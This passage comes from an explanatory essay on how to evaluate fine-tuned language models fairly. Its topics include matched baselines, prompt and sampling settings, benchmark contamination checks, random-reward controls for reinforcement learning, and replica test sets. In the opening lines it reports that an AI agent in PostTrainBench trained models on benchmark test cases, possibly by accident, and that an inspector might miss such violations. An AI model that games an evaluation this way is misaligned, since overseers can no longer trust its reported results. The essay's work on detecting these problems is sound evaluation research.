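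GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89% result, trained three of the four base models on BFCL test cases. This may have been accidental, because the public copy of BFCL labels its test cases "train". The winning run presumably passed inspection, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their inspector can miss violations.

### Matching the two tests

A fair comparison starts with the tuned model's exact *parent*, the model its developers began with. The parent can be easy to get wrong. Llama-3-8B, for example, has both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and developers have built medical models from each. If evaluators compare a medical model with the wrong version, they mix the effect of the medical training with that of instruction tuning.

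In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models that developers had trained further on medical material, each with its own parent. The models are old by now, all built on Llama 2, Llama 3 or an early Mistral model, but the study still demonstrates the method well. The original developers had published no comparison with the parent for three of the seven model families, and no developer had tested whether its improvements were statistically significant.

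The researchers chose a prompt separately for every model. They wrote eleven prompt formats, which differed in details such as punctuation and headings, and ten sets of three solved examples. For each model and each set of questions, they tried all 110 combinations on a *validation set*, a group of up to 500 questions set aside for such choices, and used the best combination on the test questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted one model as better than the other only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

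This part of the study compared ten medical models with the models they came from on three sets of questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt. Of the 30 comparisons, the medical models won 8 (26.7%), tied 5 (16.7%) and lost 17 (56.7%), so in most cases they did significantly worse.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison as a careless evaluator might, choosing the prompt that suited each medical model, giving the same prompt to its parent and counting any difference in accuracy as a win for the more accurate model. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate on clinical notes rose from 28.0% to 60.0%. On questions of medical knowledge, it rose from 9.0% (8 of 89 comparisons) to 74.2% (66 of 89).

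Part of that increase comes from ignoring significance, which turns ties into wins and losses, but changing the prompt alone can reverse a result. With three examples and the significance test applied, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4% when each model had its own prompt. When both models used Clinical-Camel-70B's prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one set of questions, the two prompts used different examples but otherwise differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer", which were asterisks and equals signs in one prompt and hash marks and colons in the other.

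A base model is at a particular disadvantage when the prompt contains no examples. Clinical-Camel was tuned from Llama-2-70B, which had no instruction tuning. Without examples, Clinical-Camel beat Llama-2-70B on seven of eight sets of clinical-note questions and tied on the eighth. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel lost on two of the three sets tested and tied on the other. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the examples left too little room in the prompt for the five sets with the longest notes, which included those where Clinical-Camel had gained most.

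Evaluators should also fix the rule for extracting answers before they see any results. Jeong and colleagues tried two rules. Under the first, the model wrote freely and they searched its reply for the correct option. Under the second, it could choose only among the option letters. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, a medical model, often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. Without examples in the prompt, it lost to its parent on all eight sets of clinical-note questions under the first rule. Under the second, it won on four, tied on one and lost on three. Format failures can therefore hide a tuned model's ability as well as an untuned model's. When the prompt included three examples, the second rule reduced the share of losses on clinical notes across all ten medical models from 56.7% to 43.3%, which is an improvement but still not a success.

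### Settings, tools and attempts

A fair test also depends on the settings for generating text. *Temperature* controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and *top-p* restricts it to the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effect of these settings on nine models' scores on maths problems. Changing the temperature alone moved a score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p alone by up to 8. Models also lost points when the limit on reply length cut off their reasoning before they reached an answer.

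Giving both models identical values can be unfair because, as with prompts, a temperature that suits the tuned model may not suit its parent. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best values for each model and then keeping that model's values fixed across all benchmarks. Evaluators need to put equal effort into the search for each model. They should also search on validation questions, because choosing the best of many temperatures on the benchmark itself would select for luck.

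Hardware and software can also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, its score on the 2024 AIME exam varied by up to 8 points. They also compared two common evaluation programs. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. The simplest precaution is to run the tuned and untuned models on the same machines with the same software, rather than rely on a published score for the untuned model.

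A model's tools and the program it runs in can also have a large effect on its score. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max, run as an agent, averaged 19.7 in OpenAI's own program, Codex CLI, and 7.7 in an open-source one, OpenCode. If a team tested an untuned model in the weaker program and a tuned one in the stronger, it could measure a 12-point gain even if the two models were equally good.

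Both models must also get the same number of attempts. Suppose two identical models each have a 30% chance of solving each problem. If one gets a single attempt and the other gets four, with credit for any success, their scores will be 30% and 76%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives such unequal budgets as one reason to doubt many reported gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It also warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. If an untuned model leaves 20% of the questions on a four-option test unanswered and tuning makes it guess instead, its score will rise by about 5 points with no gain in knowledge, and it will give more wrong answers. Evaluators can catch this by counting wrong answers and abstentions separately.

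Finally, evaluators should run each model several times. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on the 2024 exam varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small, with error bars on the result.

### Reinforcement-learning gains under a fairer test

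In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They compared the score each paper gave for the untuned model with scores for the same model from official releases or standardised tests. Most of the papers gave the untuned model a score that was far too low. In quite a few cases, the tuned model scored lower than the untuned model did in a proper test.

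One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 28.8 points, but even training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. The starting score was about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untuned model using a better test. Training that rewarded only the right answer format added 16.4 points, which would bring the score to about 65%, almost the same as the untuned model's score on the better test. This suggests that much of the reported improvement came from correcting the answer format.

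But the two starting scores come from different test setups, and the better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues used published numbers and did not rerun the trained models. Their analysis is good evidence that the papers hadn't established the gains they reported, but it doesn't show how large the gains would have been in a matched test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both the tuned models and their parents. The table gives the gain over the parent, in percentage points, for four models trained with reinforcement learning. The first two come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on a larger model's written reasoning, and the last two from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model.

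| Tuned model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME, but Open-RS1 showed almost no gain once its untuned parent was tested fairly. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The two models trained from Qwen made large, statistically significant gains on MATH-500, so reinforcement learning can improve on a fairly tested parent. On AIME, however, they improved only on the 2024 exam.

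Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this difference as overfitting, and a comparison of gains should reveal this kind of gap. Other explanations are possible. The later exam seems to have been harder for these models, since the parent scored 8.7% on it and 20.7% on the earlier one, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included the 2024 questions. With a poor baseline, however, nobody could have separated this gap from the effects of format.

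### Whether careful prompting is a kind of tuning

Trying 110 prompts and keeping the best is a search for a higher score, so a model prompted this way is arguably no longer untuned. Choosing among prompts doesn't change the model itself, but neither does choosing among versions of a model, which counts as tuning. The search can also select a prompt that scored well by luck.

Jeong and colleagues' procedure deals with most of this problem. They chose the prompts on validation questions and scored the models on other questions, so a prompt that happened to suit the validation set had no advantage in the final test. They also applied the same search to both models. If searching for prompts is a small amount of tuning, both models received it, and the difference between them still reflects the medical training. Jeong and colleagues concede that a "truly" zero-shot user may have no validation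 questions with which to choose a prompt.

The objection is much weaker against simple measures. Chandak and colleagues distinguish unusual methods of drawing out a model's hidden abilities from ordinary corrections, such as using the right format, the recommended temperature and a few solved examples. They admit that comparing a tuned model without examples to an untuned model with them isn't entirely fair. But they regard examples as a baseline that needs no extra training, and say any method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat it. This standard seems right to me for claims about ability, because three or four examples can show a model what an answer should look like but can't teach it much mathematics.

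It is harder to judge whether a longer prompt is fair, because the model may learn something new from a hundred solved problems or a textbook chapter. It therefore makes sense to set limits in advance on the number of formats, the number of examples and the length of the prompt, and to apply the same limits to both models. The examples should come from training data, never from the test.

The right baseline also depends on the question. People who type a plain request into a chatbot don't supply solved examples, so for them the rise from 7.5 to 23.2 in PostTrainBench is real. The scores with examples are more useful for judging whether the best agent taught its models any competition maths, and there the base models got 5.1% on AIME and the agent's models 5.0%. Reporting both baselines takes little extra work and gives a rough idea of how much of the gain could have come from a better prompt.

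A method that takes more compute is to give both models the same further training before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with practice on the test format. Jeong and colleagues trained each medical model and the model it was built from on the same questions. On medical knowledge, the medical models then won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, though their average advantage was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. The earlier medical training had therefore taught the models a little medical knowledge that prompting hadn't brought out, but almost nothing that helped them answer questions about clinical notes.

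## When the untuned model is not a clean baseline

Comparing a tuned model with a fairly tested untuned model shows what the tuning changed, but not whether the untuned model's score was sound. Suppose a base model scores 75 on a benchmark and 55 on equally hard held-out cases, and the tuned model scores 78 and 58. Both gains are 3 points, so the gap in gains is zero, which correctly describes the effect of tuning. But both models score 20 points higher on the benchmark than on the held-out cases. The tuned model inherited this flaw from the base model, so it cancels out when the gains are compared.

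Evaluators can see the 20 points if they report scores as well as gains. But to interpret that figure, they have to know that the held-out cases are as hard as the benchmark cases. A comparison of gains depends much less on this, since harder cases lower both models' scores.

An inherited flaw can also distort the gap. If the base model scores 99 because it has memorised the answers, tuning can add at most one point on the benchmark, and the gap may be negative however narrow the tuning was. The base model may also have memorised the answers but write them in a form the scorer rejects. Tuning then corrects the form, and the benchmark score rises far more than the held-out score. Evaluators would probably blame the tuning for this gap, although the contamination happened in pretraining.

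### Looking for test questions in base models

After answering a question, a base model will usually write another in the same style. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers used this tendency to test four public base models for contamination across 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it write past its answer until it reached a length limit. If it then wrote other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt, it had very probably trained on them.

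The researchers counted a test case as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer within one item. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so other working programs did not count.

Chance is unlikely to explain such close matches to benchmark questions. After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". In one run on OpenBookQA, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the benchmark's completely.

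The researchers then recalculated every benchmark score, marking the leaked cases wrong but keeping them in the total. They call the result the *Anti-Hack score*. The table gives the percentage of leaked cases on five of the benchmarks, followed by the average scores across all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
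| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first of the four to last. Its original HumanEval score was 100%, so tuning could only leave that score unchanged or lower it, and a team that tuned ERNIE for programming could learn nothing from the change.

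### What the Anti-Hack score measures

ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval is only 3.66% because 158 of the 164 problems had leaked. ERNIE solved all six of the others, and 6 out of 164 is the highest score any model with that many leaked problems could get. The score therefore reflects the amount of leakage and can't be used to judge ERNIE's programming skill.

A simple alternative is to score the leaked cases and the remaining cases separately. This table covers ERNIE only, and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures. All numbers are percentages.

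| Benchmark | Cases leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Score on leaked cases | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92 | 86 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 |

The clearest sign of an inflated score is on GPQA, where ERNIE got 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole benchmark, so ERNIE's lead seems to come from the leaked questions. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions as on the leaked ones. Either it could have answered most of the leaked questions anyway, or it had also seen many of the others without reproducing them. The leaked questions may also be easier than the rest. Evaluators could check this by scoring the other models on both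 groups.

The Anti-Hack score is best understood as a lower bound, because it gives no credit for any leaked case, including those the model would have solved without seeing them. If the test found every leak, ERNIE's average without contamination would be between 68.55 and 85.17. The ranges for the other three models all lie within that one, so ERNIE's drop from first to last doesn't establish that it is the weakest of the four.

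Even the floor depends on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the reference solution, so its Anti-Hack score on that benchmark is 78.66%. When the researchers counted a question match alone as a leak, that score fell to 1.22%, and ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks fell to 60.93.

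The rule can also flag leaks where there are none. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one can often write the other. The rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test as leaked for all four models. The researchers warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still deduct them. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model loses on average.

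### Completing cut-off questions

The researchers acknowledge that finding no leaks doesn't prove a model is clean. A model may produce a memorised answer when given a question, even if it never generates that question unprompted. It may also have trained on paraphrases, which the matching rule excludes.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut each test problem off after 60% of its text and checked whether the model could complete it word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model in many of the reinforcement-learning studies discussed earlier, completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems, despite seeing only part of each question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%.

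The Llama model serves as a comparison here because some endings are easy to guess, and its score gives a rough idea of how many. This comparison matters more when the prompt reveals more of the question. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, which should not count as proof of contamination. Newer problems provide a second check. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, neither Qwen2.5 nor Llama completed any problem from its first 60%.

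Contamination may also help explain why the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the 2024 AIME exam but not on the 2025 one. Wu and colleagues found that the untuned model could complete six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025, so tuning may have drawn out answers the model had already memorised.

### Giving every model the same practice

Even without contamination, some base models have an advantage over others because they were trained on the kind of task in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same training on such tasks before the test, which almost eliminated the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K.

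The practice material was about 100,000 examples from other benchmarks' training sets for multiple choice, and about 600,000 worked problems for maths. Each model trained on the material three times. Older models improved much more than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already trained on similar material.

To test the method, the researchers deliberately created the problem by training copies of the older models on the practice material. This gave the copies a lead over the originals of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both the copies and the originals received further practice, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. So the method can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

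Unequal practice can also change which models look best. Without extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Meta's Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. When all three families had the same practice, their scores rose with pretraining compute at much the same rate.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea more widely. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of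 about 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it.

The benchmark rankings might agree after fine-tuning only because every benchmark then measures how well a model responds to fine-tuning. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the base models, without any extra training, by how well they predicted new text from 2025. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning revealed something the base models already had. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51.

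Equal practice mainly equalises familiarity with the task and its format. It doesn't erase memorised answers or give them to other models. If the base model in the opening example had memorised part of the benchmark, most of the 20-point difference would probably remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have evidence that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. The lead almost disappeared when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of asking for a letter, whereas memorised answers should help with both. But that result is an average over many models, and a single model like ERNIE could still be badly contaminated.

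Training a model for a test beforehand also changes what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, meaning its score after such training, from its performance as released. Someone choosing a base model to adapt needs to know its potential, but someone using a finished chatbot needs to know how it performs as released. If tuning taught the chatbot to follow instructions, teaching the untuned model the same skill before the test would hide that useful improvement.

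Fine-tuning both models before comparing them isn't always possible, because many benchmarks no longer come with training questions and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. The fine-tuning must also be long enough for the less prepared model to catch up. A few hundred examples might teach both models the answer format but still leave one far behind at the task.

### Tuning a copy with random rewards

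Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems by rewarding correct answers, but the training may also bring out a format, a habit or a memorised answer that the untuned model already had. Evaluators can separate these effects by training a second copy of the untuned model in the same way but with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the copy can't learn that from them.

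In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1 in the published paper. The researchers also selected problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded it for giving that answer, which raised the score by 24.1 points.

Comparing the model with the random-reward copy largely avoids the dispute over the starting score, because both began as the same untuned model. Whatever that score was, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones, so most of the 29.1-point gain didn't depend on correct marking.

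On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards generally had little effect or lowered the score. When the score drops, the copy trained on random rewards is a poor substitute for the untuned model. If random rewards lower a model's score by 6 points and correct rewards raise it by 2, the two tuned copies differ by 8 points, but the gain over the untuned model is only 2. Evaluators should report comparisons with both the untuned model and the randomly rewarded copy.

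#### What the random rewards bring out

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. The untuned model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers. But even if every answer had used code, at the same 60.9% success rate, the score would have risen by only about 11.5 points, roughly half the actual gain. Something else must also have improved, and answer formatting is an obvious candidate.

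In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen such habits because the training algorithm, as a safety measure, caps the proportional change in a token's probability. This would favour what the model already tends to write. With a cap of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but from 1% to only 1.2%.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute most of the effect to contamination. They generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorised and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave only small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, because the new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, so novelty is not the only way they differ from MATH-500.

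Two later studies suggest that both accounts are incomplete. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the model often improved with the cap switched off. Random rewards also improved a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They argue that strong models benefit because more of the randomly rewarded answers happen to be correct. The Llama result, which they present as evidence against contamination, is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

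*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using newly generated school maths problems and checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average at the end of ordinary pretraining, but 26.8 points, from a starting score of 13.5%, shortly after the developers had switched to more carefully chosen, task-focused data. The model can't have memorised the new problems, so a large gain from random rewards doesn't prove contamination. It may show only that the model had an ability it wasn't yet using reliably.

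Chen and colleagues' account doesn't fully explain these results either. When Mao and colleagues trained the two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later one still gained more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings.

#### Using the result

Evaluators can use the comparison without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a model trained with correct rewards gains 20 points on the benchmark and 8 on held-out cases, a gap of 12. If a copy trained with random rewards gains 14 and 2, its gap is also 12. Correct rewards then added 6 points to both scores, and the gap probably comes from something the untuned model already had. If the random-reward copy has no gap, the correct rewards are a much more likely cause of the gap in the first model.

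One copy trained with random rewards is not enough, however, because a single run could make correct marking look either essential or useless. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards eight times. Four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did far worse. The average effect for that checkpoint was a gain of 26.8 points, the largest among twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training. At the other extreme, one checkpoint lost an average of 11.8 points.

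### Tuning a copy on unrelated data

Any further training may change a model's style, the length of its answers or how often it follows instructions. Evaluators can find out how much of a gain comes from these general effects by tuning a copy of the untuned model for the same number of steps on material unrelated to the benchmark. If a model tuned on medical questions gains 6 points on a medical benchmark and a copy tuned on cookery questions gains 5, the medical content probably contributed very little.

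It can be hard to decide what counts as unrelated. In another experiment with random rewards, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set form. The model started at 20.5% on real problems, and the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, every score they recorded was between 14.5% and 23%.

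An instruction alone can bring out an ability, even with no problem to solve. If the medical and cookery training both include an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a letter, comparing them isolates the effect of the medical content. If only the medical training includes it, the comparison also captures the effect of the instruction.

### Previous releases and rivals

Outsiders often can't get the untuned version of a commercial model, so they may have to compare the tuned model with its previous release. This can show when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, for instance, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 and shows that the newer model recalls hidden test rules much more often. But a new release may differ in size, pretraining data and tuning all at once, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. If the earlier release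 is already contaminated, it will also hide the flaw, just as a contaminated base model does.

In the opening example, it can help to test a model from another developer. Suppose one tuned for general use scores 62 on the benchmark and 60 on the held-out cases. The held-out cases are then probably only a little harder than the benchmark, and most of the 20-point difference is specific to the first model and its parent, which neither model's scores could have shown alone.

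But if the rival's scores also differ by 20 points, the held-out cases may be harder, or both developers may have trained on the benchmark. Comparing several rivals helps, but developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may share the contamination. A model released before the benchmark is useful because its developers can't have trained on the finished test set, although older models may lack practice with the format.

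Comparing a tuned model with a rival is less useful for measuring what a particular round of tuning achieved. The agents' narrow wins over official models in PostTrainBench are an example. Comparing a specialised model with a general one is more useful for finding out what the specialised model has lost, but this requires testing both on other tasks.

### Letting the base model try many times

Tuning can make a model more likely to give an answer it previously found only occasionally. To check for this, evaluators can use *pass@k*, which gives the untuned model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A tuned model that solves such problems 56% of the time on its first attempt may simply have become more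 consistent.

A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning on the scale of open research projects brings out reasoning abilities the base model already has rather than teaching it new ones. Shao and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) among the work supporting this claim. The gains from random rewards fit it, at least for Qwen.

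Wu and colleagues found a case that fits less well. They adopted Yue and colleagues' measure as a plausible upper limit on what the untuned model could do, and adapted it for their new arithmetic problems. Exact answers to these problems were almost impossible, so they scored each answer by how close it was and took the best of 16. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on average than its untuned version's best of 16, but a Llama model of similar size did not. So reinforcement learning can take a model past what it could do in 16 attempts, though more attempts might have matched it.

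Given enough attempts, a model will produce almost any possible answer. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will be right at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. This makes pass@k useless for multiple choice. It works best where a lucky guess is unlikely, as with long calculations or programs that must pass many tests. Memorised answers also count as successes, so a high pass@k can reflect contamination.

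Tuning can still be useful when the untuned model has a high pass@k. Someone who asks a question once can't use a correct answer that appears in one of 16 attempts, unless there is a way to recognise it. For that person, a rise from 5% to 56% on the first attempt is a large improvement, though it would be misleading to call it a new ability.

### Choosing a comparison

The best comparison depends on what evaluators most need to find out. If they suspect that the base model is contaminated, a rival model is more informative than another copy of the same model, which would be contaminated too. If they doubt that the training taught the model anything, they should first compare it with a copy trained on random rewards or unrelated data.

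| Comparison | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | How much did the tuning change the score? | Both models may have the same inflated score |
| Tuned and untuned models after equal practice | Did the tuning add more than practice on the task would? | Memorised answers can survive the practice |
| Copy tuned with random rewards | How much of the gain depended on correct marking? | Results vary widely between runs |
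| Copy tuned on unrelated data | Would any similar training have raised the score? | Shared instructions may bring out the same ability |
| Previous release | When did this behaviour first appear? | Many things may have changed at once |
| Rival tuned for general use | Are the held-out cases harder for other models too? | The rival may be contaminated as well |
| Untuned model with many attempts | Could the untuned model already find the answer sometimes? | Lucky guesses and memorised answers count as successes |

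## Making held-out cases that test the same ability

Good held-out cases differ from the benchmark in whatever the tuning may have exploited and match it in everything else. Doing both is hard because cases very similar to the benchmark share its flaws, including any weakness in its grader. Requests from real users avoid those flaws, but they may be harder or require other abilities, which would make a low score difficult to interpret.

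### Splitting the benchmark at random

The easiest method is to set aside a random part of the benchmark before tuning begins. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance, but the difference can be large enough to matter. If a team sets aside 200 of 1,000 questions and a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, its scores on the two parts will differ by up to about 7 points in 95% of splits.

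If a model gains far more on the questions used for tuning than on the held-out questions, it has probably learned those particular questions. Similar gains on both are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the same people wrote both sets and the same grader marks them. A random split also can't undo earlier contamination, because if the whole benchmark was in the pretraining data, the held-out questions were too.

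Related questions, such as WinoGrande's paired sentences, have to be either all held out or all used for tuning. If a team holds out a fifth of those sentences at random, about 80% of the held-out sentences will have the other half of their pair in the tuning set. The same problem arises with several questions about one passage or several bugs in one codebase.

### Writing a replica

Another option is to write new questions to the benchmark's specification. The best-known example is GSM1k, a replica of the school maths benchmark GSM8K, which Zhang, Da and colleagues described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write roughly 1,200 problems without using language models, and kept the problems private. To check that the two sets were comparable, they compared the number of steps in each solution, the size of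 the answers and the share of problems that people could solve.

The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points, down from 13 in an early draft. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many problems they had never seen, so they had learned some maths as well as some of GSM8K.

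Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the drop. Training on very similar problems or choosing the version of a model that did best on GSM8K could also cause a drop.

A replica keeps the benchmark's format and marking, so it won't expose a model that exploits either. It is also expensive, and a drop in score is only as convincing as the evidence that the new questions are no harder than the originals.

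### Matching the difficulty

The most direct check is to give both sets to people who don't know which questions are new, and compare how many they solve and how long they take. But selecting questions by their measured difficulty can introduce a bias, as happened with a replica of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs and matched them to the old ones by how often people agreed with the label. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

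Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that most of this drop came from the matching. Only a few people had judged each photograph, so the measured agreement scores were partly due to chance. The new photographs came from a pool with lower agreement on average, so those that matched the old ones were more likely to owe their scores to chance and were harder than those scores suggested. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

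The same thing can happen with exam questions. If writers tend to produce questions that are too hard, and a team keeps only those that three testers all solve, some of the questions it keeps will be hard ones that the testers happened to solve. The team can check for this by giving the final selection to new testers.

People and models may find different questions difficult, so it also helps to test models that predate the benchmark on both sets. If several of these models score the same on both, the new questions are probably no harder for models of that strength. The check fails if the older models are too weak, because a model that scores 2% on the original would score near zero on the replica whether the new questions were equally hard or much harder.

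The strength of the comparison model matters for another reason. The software company Cognition deliberately made the second version of its programming benchmark harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and the marking criteria are stricter (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). The table gives the scores of six models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
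|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |

If Opus 5.5's 9-point drop is used to estimate the added difficulty, the other 17 points of SWE-2's drop could be due to overfitting to version 1.1. They could also arise because harder tasks can separate models that easier ones barely distinguish. Grok 4.7 is a better comparison because it and SWE-2 had similar scores on the first version. SWE-2 dropped about 7 points more than Grok 4.7, and that difference remains unexplained.

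### Altering known tasks

Altering an existing question takes less work than writing a new one, and it keeps most of the content the same. Several later studies did this with maths problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and found that scores fell when only the numbers changed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two altered versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, one that could still be solved by the original method and one that needed a new method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the versions that needed a new method than on the originals. Some models applied the old method anyway, but these versions may also be harder for a model that has never seen the originals.

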